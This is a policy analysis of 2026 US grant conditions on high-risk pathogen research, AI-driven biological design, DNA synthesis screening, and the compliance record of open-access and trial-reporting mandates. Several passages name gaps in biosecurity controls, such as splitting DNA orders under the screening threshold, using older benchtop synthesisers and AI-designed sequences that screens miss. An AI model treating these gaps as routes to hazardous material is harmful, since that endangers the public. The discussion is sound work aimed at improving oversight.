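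Research that is "not prohibited" is not entirely exempt. The policy counts bioinformatics as life sciences research and requires all such research at federally funded institutions to be evaluated. A team that only builds models would therefore seem to need an attestation for its grant application. Both gain-of-function groups require work "with a biological agent", meaning a microbe, a toxin or some component of one. A sequence in a computer file is none of these, so the team could truthfully sign a negative attestation.

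A hypothetical university team wants to help vaccine makers prepare for changes in a respiratory virus. It uses a federal grant to train a biological design tool on published data about the virus. The tool generates thousands of variants that have never existed and ranks them by how well each might escape people's current immunity. The team now has a list of candidates for a more dangerous virus, but up to this point it has no duty beyond the attestation.

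The team next writes a proposal to make and test the twenty highest-ranked variants. The full duties begin at this point, before anyone orders DNA or handles a sample. The lead researcher must consider whether the plan seeks to disrupt a useful immune response, the second outcome on the list, and whether the result could seriously harm society. If the answer to both is yes, no federal agency may fund the work. If the answer is only possibly yes, the team must go through its institution's committee, prepare a mitigation plan and undergo a federal review. The mitigation plan is meant to produce changes such as redesigning the project to test an isolated fragment that cannot infect anyone.

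There is a reasonable case for restricting the making of the agent but not its design. Many computer designs do not work, and reviewers have much more to assess once an experiment is planned. A ban on design would also catch a large amount of vaccine and drug research. But a design file is easier to copy than a virus, and if the imagined team published its ranked list and a company without federal money made the variants, neither would have broken a grant condition. Under the policy's definitions, information can be hazardous, and researchers must consider informational risks when they evaluate a project, but the policy sets up no review for a hazardous design. The 2024 policy encouraged institutions to oversee models of this kind, advice that the 2026 policy omits.

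For computational work, the ban depends on who is involved, not on how dangerous the design is. A federal agency could fund an American laboratory to design a new virus on a computer, but it could not fund a laboratory in China, which the executive order gives as an example of a country of concern, to model a harmless enzyme. This makes sense as a research security rule, but it does little to control hazardous designs.

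The clause also relies on the proposal to describe the experiment, which a proposal for a self-driving laboratory cannot fully do because software chooses experiments as the work proceeds. The duty to keep evaluating ongoing research would still apply, so the lead researcher would have to notice if the software's choices moved towards a listed outcome. Robots running over a weekend might finish several rounds of experiments before anyone checked. The policy does not mention autonomous experiments, and a researcher facing a sanction for failing to recognise the danger would have a poor defence in saying that the software chose the experiment.

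### Reactions

The policy drew criticism even from people who had wanted stricter rules. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of risky pathogen research, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The wording allows for both, because an agency could take "substantial risk" to mean more likely than not, which would ban very little, or one chance in a hundred, which could stop a good deal of ordinary infectious-disease research.

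Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, was harsher. She thought the policy was "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. She also objected that researchers cannot always predict an experiment's result, which is why they run it. The policy partly meets this objection by requiring evaluation throughout a project, but the first attestation is still due before there are any results.

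The American Society for Microbiology (now ASM) warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, gave a more mixed view in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre. He saw the policy as a step towards holding other countries to American standards, but for domestic research he favoured investment in safe facilities and training over a ban.

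The government answers that some research is too risky whatever its benefits. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Bhattacharya called the policy a "paradigm shift" and urged scientists to weigh the risks and benefits of every experiment, even those outside the high-risk groups. HHS's preparedness office, ASPR, describes the policy in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* as a "single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. It adds that the government does not intend to impede basic or applied research or the development of medical countermeasures. The policy does set a single standard, but it is hard to call that standard clear because "substantial risk" is undefined.

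The earlier suspension already provides some evidence of the chilling effect. NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research two days after the 2025 order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. It later paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the translated *Science* article. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics, so few experts expect it to start a dangerous epidemic. The risk is greater if an experiment makes the bacterium resistant to those antibiotics. The pauses on antibody research are harder to defend, since those projects did not use the pathogens directly. These cases show that a broad definition can stop work very different from the experiments that caused the original alarm. NIH acted before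 the new review body existed, however, so they are not evidence of how that body would have ruled.

### The deadlines

Counting from 20 July 2026, agencies had until 18 October to set up the federal review body and until 17 November to issue guidance. The *Science* article gives the deadline for the review body as 26 October, 90 days after the public release. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees and name their contacts.

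It is unclear whether the agencies met either of their deadlines. A Congressional Research Service briefing on AI and biosecurity, updated on 16 November, described the policy without mentioning a working review body or any agency guidance. This is only weak evidence that the deadlines were missed, because the briefing is short and mainly about AI. The policy is also inconsistent about the deadline for agency guidance, allowing 180 days in its opening section and 120 in a later one. NIH committed to the shorter period in its notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

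Delay mainly hurts the researchers whose projects NIH has paused. The notice keeps those projects on hold until NIH has its own requirements, and the general suspension ends only when both the guidance and the review body are in place. The notice does not mention AI or computational research. Unless an agency explains the clause, a team that wants to make something its model designed must use those three sentences to work out which attestation to sign.

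## The rule that US grantees buy DNA from screened suppliers

A team with a list of AI-designed variants cannot test any of them until it has the DNA. Most laboratories order DNA from companies that build it to a customer's specification, and some own a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes it on site. Synthesis is therefore the step at which many computer designs become physical material. A second US grant condition, separate from the July policy on high-risk research, applies here. It will require grantees to buy only from suppliers that carry out nucleic acid synthesis screening, meaning checks on who is ordering a sequence and whether the sequence is hazardous. (Nucleic acids are DNA and its chemical relative RNA.)

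In one respect, screening DNA orders suits AI-driven experiments better than advance review does, because the laboratory needs new DNA for every round and the supplier can check each batch before making it.

### Reaching a company that holds no grant

The condition puts pressure on suppliers only through the risk of losing federally funded customers. Molecular Assemblies responds to this pressure in its *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*. The company notes that recipients of federal research money have to buy from suppliers that follow the government's screening rules, then attests that it follows them.

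A supplier has a financial reason to start screening if its profit from grantees exceeds the cost of screening. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company sells $20 million of DNA a year at a 20 per cent profit margin, and that screening would cost it $400,000 a year. If grantees account for a quarter of its sales, they bring in $1 million of profit and screening is worth the cost. If they account for 5 per cent, they bring in $200,000 and the company does better to lose their business. The condition therefore puts the most pressure on companies that sell mainly to universities.

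American buyers make 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). Mehta and Hopkins expect US requirements to change foreign suppliers' practices too, because those suppliers want American customers. But the figure includes drug companies, many of which hold no federal grant and may buy from anyone, so a grant condition gives suppliers less reason to change than the size of the US market suggests.

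### Voluntary screening

DNA companies began screening on their own initiative. After the anthrax letters of 2001, a firm called Blue Heron Biotech agreed to try out software that compared each order with the genomes of select agents, the pathogens and toxins under federal control, and staff looked into any matches (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, 2026).

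Many other companies screened only sometimes or not at all. In June 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* ordered a piece of smallpox DNA under an invented company name and had it delivered to a house in London. The piece was 78 bases (the chemical letters of DNA) long, out of about 185,000 in the whole genome, so it posed little danger itself. That December the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended common screening standards and proposed making federal funding conditional on the use of suppliers that met them. An interagency group preferred voluntary guidance, which the government could update easily without needing a new regulator. The White House adopted the funding condition more than seventeen years after the board proposed it.

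DNA manufacturers disagreed about how much screening they could afford, because expert review of every match was expensive and the price of DNA was falling. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a cheaper system that would automatically compare orders with a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would update. Critics thought it less effective than the screening many firms already did, and its backers dropped it within months. That November, both manufacturers and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol. HHS issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and a broader version in 2023. According to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, the 2023 version also advises makers of benchtop synthesis machines to check sequences and customers.

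Voluntary screening left companies that screened at a disadvantage. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) pointed out that some suppliers, including American ones, skip screening to cut costs, which lets them charge less. A purchasing condition offsets part of that advantage by reserving some customers for companies that screen.

### The 2024 framework

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for such a condition, and the White House science office, OSTP, published the details in April 2024 in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Federal agencies were to require life-science grantees to buy DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that complied with the framework. The framework presented screening as a way to manage the risks of AI while keeping its benefits for biology.

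A supplier could qualify by attesting that it complied. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024), a guide for makers of benchtop machines, a company had to either post a statement on a public website or give one to both the customer and the funding agency. Eurofins Genomics, a large supplier, issued one such statement, *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*. These statements are evidence of compliance but provide little evidence of the rule's effect. Mehta and Hopkins report that major suppliers already commonly screened their orders by 2024, while smaller ones were inconsistent. A large company could therefore sign without changing anything, and no agency had tested whether its screening worked.

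The framework had little time to change how the smaller companies operated. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which put the framework's standing in doubt. Its first stage was due to start on 26 April, and nine days later Executive Order 14292 directed OSTP to revise or replace it within 90 days. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan again called for institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers, with enforcement in place of voluntary attestation, but OSTP missed its deadline by 15 months. In a mid-2026 letter to OSTP, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) complained that more than 400 days after the order it was unclear whether a new framework existed.

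### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. Under it, recipients of federal life-science funding and their subrecipients, such as a partner university that receives part of a grant, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from "Adherent Suppliers". According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, HHS will keep a public list of these suppliers with the Department of Agriculture.

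To get on the list, a supplier must send orders of 50 or more bases to a screener that NIST has verified. It must also confirm who its customers are, report flagged orders to the federal authorities and keep its records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of hazardous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them, and test screeners and suppliers by posing as an adversary, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

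The table compares these rules with the 2024 framework. The framework's dates and thresholds come from *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a supplier screens | The supplier's own attestation | A NIST-verified screener and a place on the federal list |
| Shortest sequence screened | 200 bases, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 bases |
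| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
| Reports of suspicious orders | From the supplier | From the screener as well as the supplier |
| Full effect | Planned for October 2026 | October 2027 |

A lower length threshold catches more hazards but also raises more false alarms, because harmless organisms share many short stretches of DNA with dangerous ones. Somebody has to investigate each alarm. The *Guardian*'s 78-base order would have been too short for the first stage of the 2024 framework, but the 2026 policy covers it.

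The rule on benchtop machines is the larger change for a self-driving laboratory, where software could design a sequence and print it the same night without involving an outside company. Under the new policy, a compliant machine must get authorisation for each job, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions.

Screening is meant to keep hazardous sequences from people with no legitimate need for them, so it does not replace the July policy's review of experiments. If a university virologist orders part of a dangerous virus, the supplier may flag the sequence, confirm the customer's identity and institution, and ship it. The institution's review committee and the funder are responsible for judging whether the experiment is wise. Checking the customer also does not reveal whether a person or a program chose the sequence. The Congressional Research Service notes that the screening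 policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of biological design tools.

The penalties for grantees resemble those in the July policy, including liability under the False Claims Act and up to five years of ineligibility. The government is phasing in the requirements over 340 days, so none of them applies in full yet.

### Objections

The main complaint is that the policy covers only people who receive federal money. An estimated 25 per cent of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and individuals without grants can also order DNA. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, told *Science* that he hoped companies would respond by screening all their customers, as 王 reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026). Some probably will, since using one procedure for everyone may be simpler than separating grantees from other customers. The policy also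 calls for implementation that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders". But NTI finds that nothing enforces this, and a supplier with only private customers gains nothing by paying for screening.

Benchtop machines already in laboratories are another gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objected that the policy applies only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require this. The gap should shrink as laboratories replace old equipment, but the policy sets no deadline. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that securing benchtop machines is essential to their plans and that, as far as they can tell, nobody works on it full-time. They run programmes at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity work and welcomed the policy as a big step.

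The new system also depends on NIST, whose duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, warned that the agency has a lot to do in little time and no guarantee of the money. The old system of attestation needed almost no government staff, but under the new one a supplier cannot qualify until NIST has verified a screener. A delay at NIST would leave grantees with few approved suppliers or force the government to postpone the requirement. NIST has worked with industry on screening standards since 2024, and Mehta and Hopkins think that reliable ways to measure screening tools are now emerging. Without such measurements, they argue, a screening mandate could become a compliance exercise that adds little security.

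Even a well-funded NIST will face technical limits. Esvelt worries that a determined person could stay under the 50-base threshold by buying short pieces from several suppliers. The second stage of the 2024 framework would have required suppliers to look for short sequences that fit together into a hazardous one. Current screening may also struggle to recognise AI-designed sequences. Gronvall notes that biologists can alter a pathogen without synthesising its DNA from scratch, which is one reason she also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

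Some critics worry about cost, and Esvelt expects a heavy workload for biosafety officers. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, reply that a UK-focused analysis found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and they expect a similar ratio in the United States. This figure depends heavily on how likely the analyst thinks an attack is, and nobody knows that likelihood precisely, so the figure is better evidence that screening is cheap than of the size of the return.

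### How many suppliers screen

Nobody has a reliable count of the DNA suppliers that screen their orders. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify from public information. That fraction probably understates the share that screen, since a company may screen its orders without saying so publicly. It also gives small and large firms equal weight, although the largest suppliers are the most likely to screen. China has no national screening policy, but two major suppliers there, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, take part in the industry consortium and attest that they screen.

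Monrad and colleagues want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to identify hazardous sequences correctly in realistic tests. They also want enough secrecy that a bad actor cannot easily tell which companies might let an order through. Grantees need the federal list to know where they may buy, but it makes that secrecy harder to maintain because it also draws attention to the companies missing from it.

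### Calls for a law

Many of those a law would affect want Congress to go further than a grant condition can. An open letter published on 3 June 2026 asked legislators to make screening and record-keeping mandatory for synthetic DNA and the equipment that makes it. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) lists life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials among the signatories. The think tank FAI, which co-organised the letter, reports in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers. Their support is partly self-interested, since manufacturers that already screen would like their competitors to bear the same cost, and AI companies may prefer a check on DNA orders to tighter rules on their models. Still, companies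 that ask for these rules would probably find them workable.

The letter urged Congress to act in its current session. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a bill in January that would extend screening to private buyers, and the House has its own bill. In November NTI was asking lawmakers to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. A statute would also be harder to undo than an executive policy, as the fate of the 2024 framework suggests.

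The British government published screening guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024, but it is voluntary and no funding condition enforces it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the EU to screen orders, with audits by member states and fines of up to 5 per cent of annual global revenue. It would cover orders from private companies, which the US policy lets suppliers fill without screening. Mehta and Hopkins expect the law to be adopted in 2027.

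## Open-access and trial-reporting mandates

Good compliance counts exist for two other mandates, but for none of the biosafety conditions described so far. One mandate requires scientists to make their papers free to read, and the other requires whoever runs a clinical trial to post its results on a public register. Both require an output instead of a plan, so anyone can check online whether it exists. Compliance was much better for papers than for trials, although NIH was responsible for enforcing both rules on the research it funds.

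### The NIH public access policy

In May 2005 NIH asked its grantees to deposit the accepted manuscript of each paper in PubMed Central, its free online archive. NIH (2009) estimated that it funded about 80,000 papers a year and had collected 19 per cent of them while deposit was voluntary. That figure covers papers from all sources, including publishers. Albanese, in *Is the NIH Mandate Working?*, put voluntary compliance at 4 per cent, probably because of a narrower count.

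In December 2007 Congress ordered NIH to require NIH-funded researchers to deposit their papers for free public release within 12 months of publication. NIH made this a condition of its awards for papers accepted from 7 April 2008, and deposits rose immediately.

| Date | Rule in force | Share of NIH-funded papers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2005 to December 2007 | Voluntary request | 19% deposited |
| April to August 2008 | Legal requirement | 56% deposited, by NIH's estimate |
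| End of 2008 | Legal requirement | 49% deposited |
| End of 2009 | Legal requirement | 70% deposited |
| 2012 | Legal requirement | 75% deposited |
| 2014 | Requirement, with payments delayed for breaches | 82% free a year after publication |

The figures from the end of 2008 to 2012 come from *Open Access Mandates* (Poynder, 2012), for which Poynder questioned NIH by email. The two rates for 2008 presumably reflect different counting methods. The last figure has a weaker source, Altmetric's collection of social media posts about a *Nature* article. Altmetric tracks online mentions of research.

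By 2012, growth had slowed. NIH wrote letters to researchers who had not deposited their papers, but The Scientist's *NIH to Enforce OA Policy* described the rule as loosely enforced, "if at all". Poynder asked how many letters NIH had sent and how many researchers it had barred from future awards. NIH replied that it had funded more than 228,000 grants in five years and kept no statistics on its compliance efforts.

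In November 2012 NIH announced that if a paper from a grant was not in the archive, it would begin holding back the next year's award until the researcher fixed the problem. NIH pays most grants a year at a time, and the researcher must file a progress report before each new payment. The program in which researchers list their papers flags any that do not comply, according to *NIH Public Access Policy*, NC State University's guide for its researchers.

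The delays began in July 2013, but researchers reacted earlier. In May, authors approved more than 10,000 manuscripts for the archive, up from an average of 5,100 a month in 2011–12, according to *NIH sees surge in open-access manuscripts* (2013) on the *Nature* news blog. Some were probably older papers that authors had neglected to deposit, so compliance rose much less than the monthly total.

Similarly, the Wellcome Trust, a large British research charity, had required open access since 2006, yet only 55 per cent of its papers complied in 2012. According to Chemistry World's *UK charitable foundation will cut the grants of scientists*, Wellcome then decided to withhold final grant payments from researchers in breach, refuse them new grants, and ignore paywalled papers when judging an applicant's record. Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don’t comply with open-access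 policy* (2014) reported that Wellcome had withheld 63 payments in a year and that compliance had risen. NIH had also delayed payments but had not counted them.

### Open access at other funders

In a 2018 *Nature* article, Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto checked whether 1.3 million papers covered by the open-access mandates of 12 North American and European funders were free to read. About two-thirds were, and roughly half of those were free both in a repository and on the journal's website, according to The Publication Plan's *Do authors comply with funder-mandated open access policies?* (2018). The share of papers free to read was about 90 per cent for NIH and Wellcome but only 23 per cent for Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (Price, 2018, *New Article*).

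Enforcement probably doesn't explain the whole gap. NIH and Wellcome had both withheld money, but medical researchers also have PubMed Central and many journals that deposit papers for them, which historians and sociologists mostly lack. The study measured only whether a paper was free, and a free paper may still breach its funder's terms, for instance by appearing in the wrong archive or too late.

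The European Union required open access under Horizon 2020, its research programme from 2014 to 2020. Grant holders had to make each paper free to read within six months of publication, or twelve in the social sciences and humanities. The Commission could reduce the grant for a breach. The Commission's 2021 monitoring study found that 83 per cent of the programme's papers were open. This is close to NIH's rate in 2014, though the two counts used different methods and deadlines.

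NIH has since ended the 12-month delay it used to allow. Authors must now make any manuscript accepted on or after 1 July 2025 free on the day of publication. NIH had planned to start in December 2025 but brought the date forward, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (2026). NIH does not appear to have published a compliance rate under the new policy, and the older figures are a poor guide because they counted papers that became free within 12 months as compliant. Universities are taking the threat to funding seriously. The University of Kansas' *Planning considerations for new NIH Public Access Policy* (2026) warned researchers in April that a breach could jeopardise their current and future NIH funding.

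Complying with an open-access mandate achieves most of its purpose, because depositing a paper makes it free to read. GAO found that public access also makes research more visible and helps readers spot faulty papers sooner. But publishers that lose subscription income are charging authors instead, and GAO estimates that agencies' annual spending on these charges may triple, leaving less for research. Some people GAO interviewed feared that journals paid by the article would lower their standards to publish more.

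### Who must post trial results

Doctors who see only the published trials of a drug can be badly misled, because successful trials are more likely to be published than failures. A 2007 US law therefore requires sponsors to post the results of many trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register that NIH runs. The law covers most trials of drugs, vaccines and medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, but not phase 1 trials, the earliest safety tests in people. The sponsor, which is the company, university or agency that initiates the trial, must register it near the start and post the results within one year of the "primary completion date", when researchers examine the last participant for the trial's main outcome. Sponsors of products that the FDA has not yet approved can apply for a delay.

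For years people disagreed about which trials the law covered. HHS settled most of these disagreements with a regulation that took effect in 2017, and the first results under it were due in January 2018. A sponsor that misses a reporting deadline risks a fine of more than $10,000 a day.

The duty also binds companies that spend their own money, so it is not itself a grant condition. But the law adds a funding sanction for trials with federal grants. Before an agency releases the rest of a grant, or a future grant to the same recipient, it must verify that the results are on the register. If they are missing, the recipient has 30 days to submit them. NIH goes further and requires results from every clinical trial it funds, including phase 1 trials, as a term of the award.

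The EU adopted a broader rule with weaker penalties. Since 2004, sponsors have had to register almost every drug trial conducted in the EU, and in 2012 the European Commission issued a guideline telling them to post results within 12 months of completion. Technical delays moved the final deadline for the backlog to 21 December 2016. The guideline carried no fines, but the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since January 2022, requires member states to set penalties.

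### How many trials reported

In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (*Lancet*, 2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre used software they had written to find every trial whose results were due under the American rule. By 16 September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9 per cent of them. Including late postings, 63.8 per cent had results by that date. The median trial took 424 days to report, 59 more than the law allows. Many sponsors posted just before the deadline, which suggests that the deadline had some influence.

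After adjusting for other features of the trials, the researchers found that companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and other non-industry sponsors had. The sponsors with the most trials had about twelve times the odds of those with the fewest. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31.4 per cent.

*Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) found that results had been reported for 49.5 per cent of the 7,274 trials that were due. Commercial sponsors had reported results for 68.1 per cent of theirs, compared with 11 per cent for non-commercial sponsors, mainly universities and hospitals.

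These percentages depend heavily on what the researchers counted. Suppose a university has 200 trials on a register, and results are due for 100 of them. It has posted results for 60 of the 100, including 40 on time. For 20 of the other 40, it has posted neither results nor the date the trial ended.

| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Results posted, out of all registered trials | 60 / 200 | 30% |
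| Results posted, out of trials due | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Results posted on time, out of trials due | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Results posted, out of trials due with a known end date | 60 / 80 | 75% |

A hostile journalist could report 30 per cent and the university's press office 75 per cent, and both would be arithmetically correct. The 30 per cent figure is unfair because it counts trials that are still running against the university, and the 75 per cent figure is inflated because the university left a field blank.

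Blank fields were a serious problem in the EU register. It gave no end date for 29 per cent of the trials it listed as finished, so Goldacre and colleagues had to exclude them. Only 22 per cent of the excluded trials that were otherwise eligible had posted results. If all of those eligible trials were due to report, the EU reporting rate would fall from 49.5 to 41 per cent.

Results missing from the register are sometimes public anyway. The same team searched by hand for results from 100 of the unreported EU trials and found them for 46 in journals and five elsewhere. Full compliance would therefore have revealed fewer unknown results than the number of unreported trials suggests, although register reports tend to be more complete than journal articles, especially about side effects.

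All these counts are several years old, and reporting may have improved. By 2021 many European universities were working through their backlogs. However, *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* raised the concern that these efforts covered only drug trials on the EU register, a small minority of the trials universities run. The EU rule does not apply to trials of surgery or psychotherapy, for example.

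### Fines and funding cuts

DeVito and colleagues found no public record of FDA enforcement under the 2017 regulation up to September 2019. They estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion in fines by then. The FDA told them it preferred voluntary compliance and would concentrate on the riskiest trials and repeat offenders. The FDA issued its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, to the drug company Acceleron.

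NIH could have used its grants instead, but an audit shows that it seldom did. In that audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General (2022) examined all 72 NIH-funded trials whose results were due in 2019 or 2020. Half were run in NIH's own laboratories and half at outside institutions such as universities.

| Results | NIH's own trials | Trials at outside institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Posted on time | 20 | 15 |
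| Posted late | 11 | 1 |
| Not posted | 5 | 20 |

NIH sent its own scientists reminders from about six months before the deadline for reporting trial results, and sent notices to 15 of the 16 who missed it. It sent outside institutions no reminders, and sent a notice for only one of their 21 overdue trials. That institution then posted its results, 299 days late. The comparison suggests that reminders and notices help, but NIH's own scientists may pay more attention to its letters because they are its employees.

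Of the 37 researchers or institutions in breach, 21 started another NIH-funded trial before posting the overdue results. An NIH official told the auditors that the agency did not restrict funding because that would halt money to the entire institution. NIH preferred to work with university staff. When the auditors checked again in February 2022, 14 of the 25 missing results had been posted, and one trial had been dropped from the count because it never recruited anyone. By then 61 of 71 trials had reported, which means many sponsors had been able to comply all along.

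### Why papers did better than trials

High compliance goes with three features: a list of what each institution must submit, an automatic check, and a funder that actually withholds money when institutions don't comply. NIH's public access policy eventually had all three, but trial-reporting mandates long lacked at least two.

| Case | List of what is owed | Automatic check | Money withheld | Compliance |
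|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH papers, 2008 to 2012 | Limited | Partial | Rarely, if ever | Rose to 75% |
| NIH papers, from 2013 | Yes, for institutions | Yes | Yes | 82% in 2014, about 90% in the 2018 study |
| US trials, 2018 to 2019 | Yes, from outside researchers | No | No known case | 64% ever, 41% on time |
| EU trials, to January 2018 | No | No | No | 49.5% |

We cannot tell from the table how much each feature contributed, because nobody assigned funders or universities to different rules at random, and NIH introduced its changes almost together. The Compliance Monitor, a tool that shows an institution which of its papers are in breach, dates from January 2013, according to an archived NIH page. The automatic check and the delayed payments followed within six months. Open access was also becoming more common generally. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory, a Canadian project, notes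 that Larivière and Sugimoto found compliance rising over time across funders. Some of NIH's later gains would therefore probably have come anyway.

There is only weak evidence that publishing a list of overdue trials is enough by itself. In 2018 the Oxford team behind the *Lancet* study launched a public website that names every overdue American trial and shows each sponsor's record. The share of trials reported on time stayed flat from July 2018 to September 2019. That is a short period, and universities that ignore a list from other academics may take one from a funder seriously.

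To check compliance, a funder needs a list of the work its mandate covers. PubMed, NIH's index of medical papers, shows what NIH grantees have published, and trial registers show which trials exist. There is no comparable register of experiments that an AI system designed or ran. A funder that required grantees to disclose such experiments would therefore struggle to identify the ones they left out.

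An automatic check seems to have helped more. From May 2008, anyone who cited their own NIH-funded paper in an application or progress report had to give its archive number, so a missing deposit became a problem when researchers sought funding. Cameron Neylon, an advocate of open research, suggested in a comment on Poynder's article that this requirement explained NIH's early lead over Wellcome. He pointed to the University of Liège, in Belgium, which had very high compliance after tying deposits to internal staff reviews. But NIH's compliance rate had levelled off near 75 per cent by 2012.

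Withholding money cannot explain the rise from 19 to 75 per cent, because NIH had hardly begun to do it. It better explains the surge of May 2013, which came after NIH had announced the delays but before it imposed any, as one would expect if researchers were acting to protect their next payment. Wellcome's experience also supports this explanation, since its mandate had been in force for six years and compliance was only 55 per cent before it began to withhold payments.

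Financial penalties are not always necessary, however. The EU sponsors with the most trials had reported results for 77.9 per cent of them without being fined under the guideline. Most of these sponsors were drug companies, which employ staff to meet regulators' deadlines and depend on those regulators to approve their products. Goldacre and colleagues suspect that many universities have no such staff and no clear rule about who should post the results. The task can fall to a researcher who has since changed jobs or retired.

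Posting trial results also takes more work than depositing a paper. An author deposits a paper by uploading an existing file, and often the publisher does it. In another comment on Poynder's article, Alicia Wise of the publisher Elsevier estimated that more than 60 per cent of the manuscripts in PubMed Central came from journals that deposit on their authors' behalf. Posting trial results means entering participant numbers, outcomes and side effects into a special format. Researchers told the inspector general's auditors that the system was hard to use and that new entries could overwrite old ones. Because of this extra work, some of the gap between papers and trials would probably remain even if both mandates were enforced identically.

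The size of the penalty also mattered. NIH could respond to a missing paper by delaying one researcher's next payment until the paper appeared. But officials believed that penalizing a missing trial result would mean stopping money to a whole university, including hundreds of scientists who had done nothing wrong, so they did not use that sanction. A funder is likely to achieve more with a small penalty it is willing to impose every time than with a large one it avoids using.

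NIH has since moved trial reporting closer to the system it uses for papers. It told the auditors that software would check each progress report from an outside institution against the trial register, and that it would withhold the next award until the institution had resolved any breach. The HHS Office of Inspector General closed its recommendations as implemented in March 2023. A new count of NIH-funded trials at universities would help test whether the check and the delayed award work for trial reporting, which is a harder task. The check may come too late, because results fall due a year after the trial's primary completion date. By then the grant may have ended, leaving no progress report to check and no further award to delay.

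## Required plans, checklists and ethics statements

The mandates for papers and trial results apply to finished work. Funders also require documents before the work starts, such as a data plan or a statement of risks. An AI risk assessment or a responsible AI use plan would be a document of this kind. These documents are harder to judge than a posted result because they consist of predictions and promises. Applicants usually comply, since an incomplete application may never reach a reviewer, but it is less clear whether the documents change the research.

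### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The closest precedent for an AI risk assessment is Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, a panel that faculty set up in 2020 to look for risks to society in proposed research. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which runs grant competitions for the university's researchers, agreed not to release money for a project until the panel had finished reviewing it. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the panel's first year.

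Stanford University already had an institutional review board, the committee that protects people who take part in research. But under US federal rules, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, according to the university's *Ethics & Society Review*. Many boards also decline to review AI projects that have no human participants.

Applicants to HAI wrote a two-part statement, typically about a page long. In the first part, they described the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the second, they set out principles for reducing those risks and explained how the project's design followed those principles. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

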